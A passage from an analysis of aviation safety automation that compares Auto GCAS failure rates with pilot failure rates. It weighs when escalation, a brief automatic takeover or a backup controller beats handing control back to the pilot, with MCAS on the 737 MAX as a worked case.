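If AFRL's 98% figure is right, $q$ is 0.02 for Auto GCAS. That is far lower than the failure probability of an unconscious pilot, for whom $p$ is 1. A backup with that failure rate would also have done much better than the light-aircraft pilots in Beringer and Harris's study, where 13 of 24 failed to recover from nose-down trim. But a backup that fails 2% of the time is worse than a pilot who fails once in 1,000 emergencies, even if it never takes over unnecessarily.

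Escalation is better than handing control to the pilot when the pilot has probably stopped flying and the sensors used for the interventions are working. A countdown that the pilot can cancel tests whether the pilot is still flying, and a comparison with independent sensors tests whether the original ones are working. The case for escalation is weaker on an airliner, where a second pilot can take over if the first is incapacitated.

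A brief takeover is better when the pilot has no time to respond and the same short manoeuvre works almost every time. The system also needs data that the fault has not corrupted, and enough control over the aircraft to complete the manoeuvre. A fighter about to hit the ground fits these conditions well, but an airliner with a false stall warning does not, because the crew usually has time and the right response depends on which instrument is wrong.

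A backup controller is better than handing control to the pilot when the fault lies in the complex controller and the backup can fly safely everywhere that controller can. It is most useful for tasks that have to continue, such as controlling an aircraft that a pilot could not keep stable by hand. MCAS's task does not have to continue, because the FAA found the MAX safe to fly without it. For MCAS, the simplest backup is to leave the stabilizer where it is while the pilot keeps flying, provided MCAS stops before the mistrim becomes too great for the pilot to hold.
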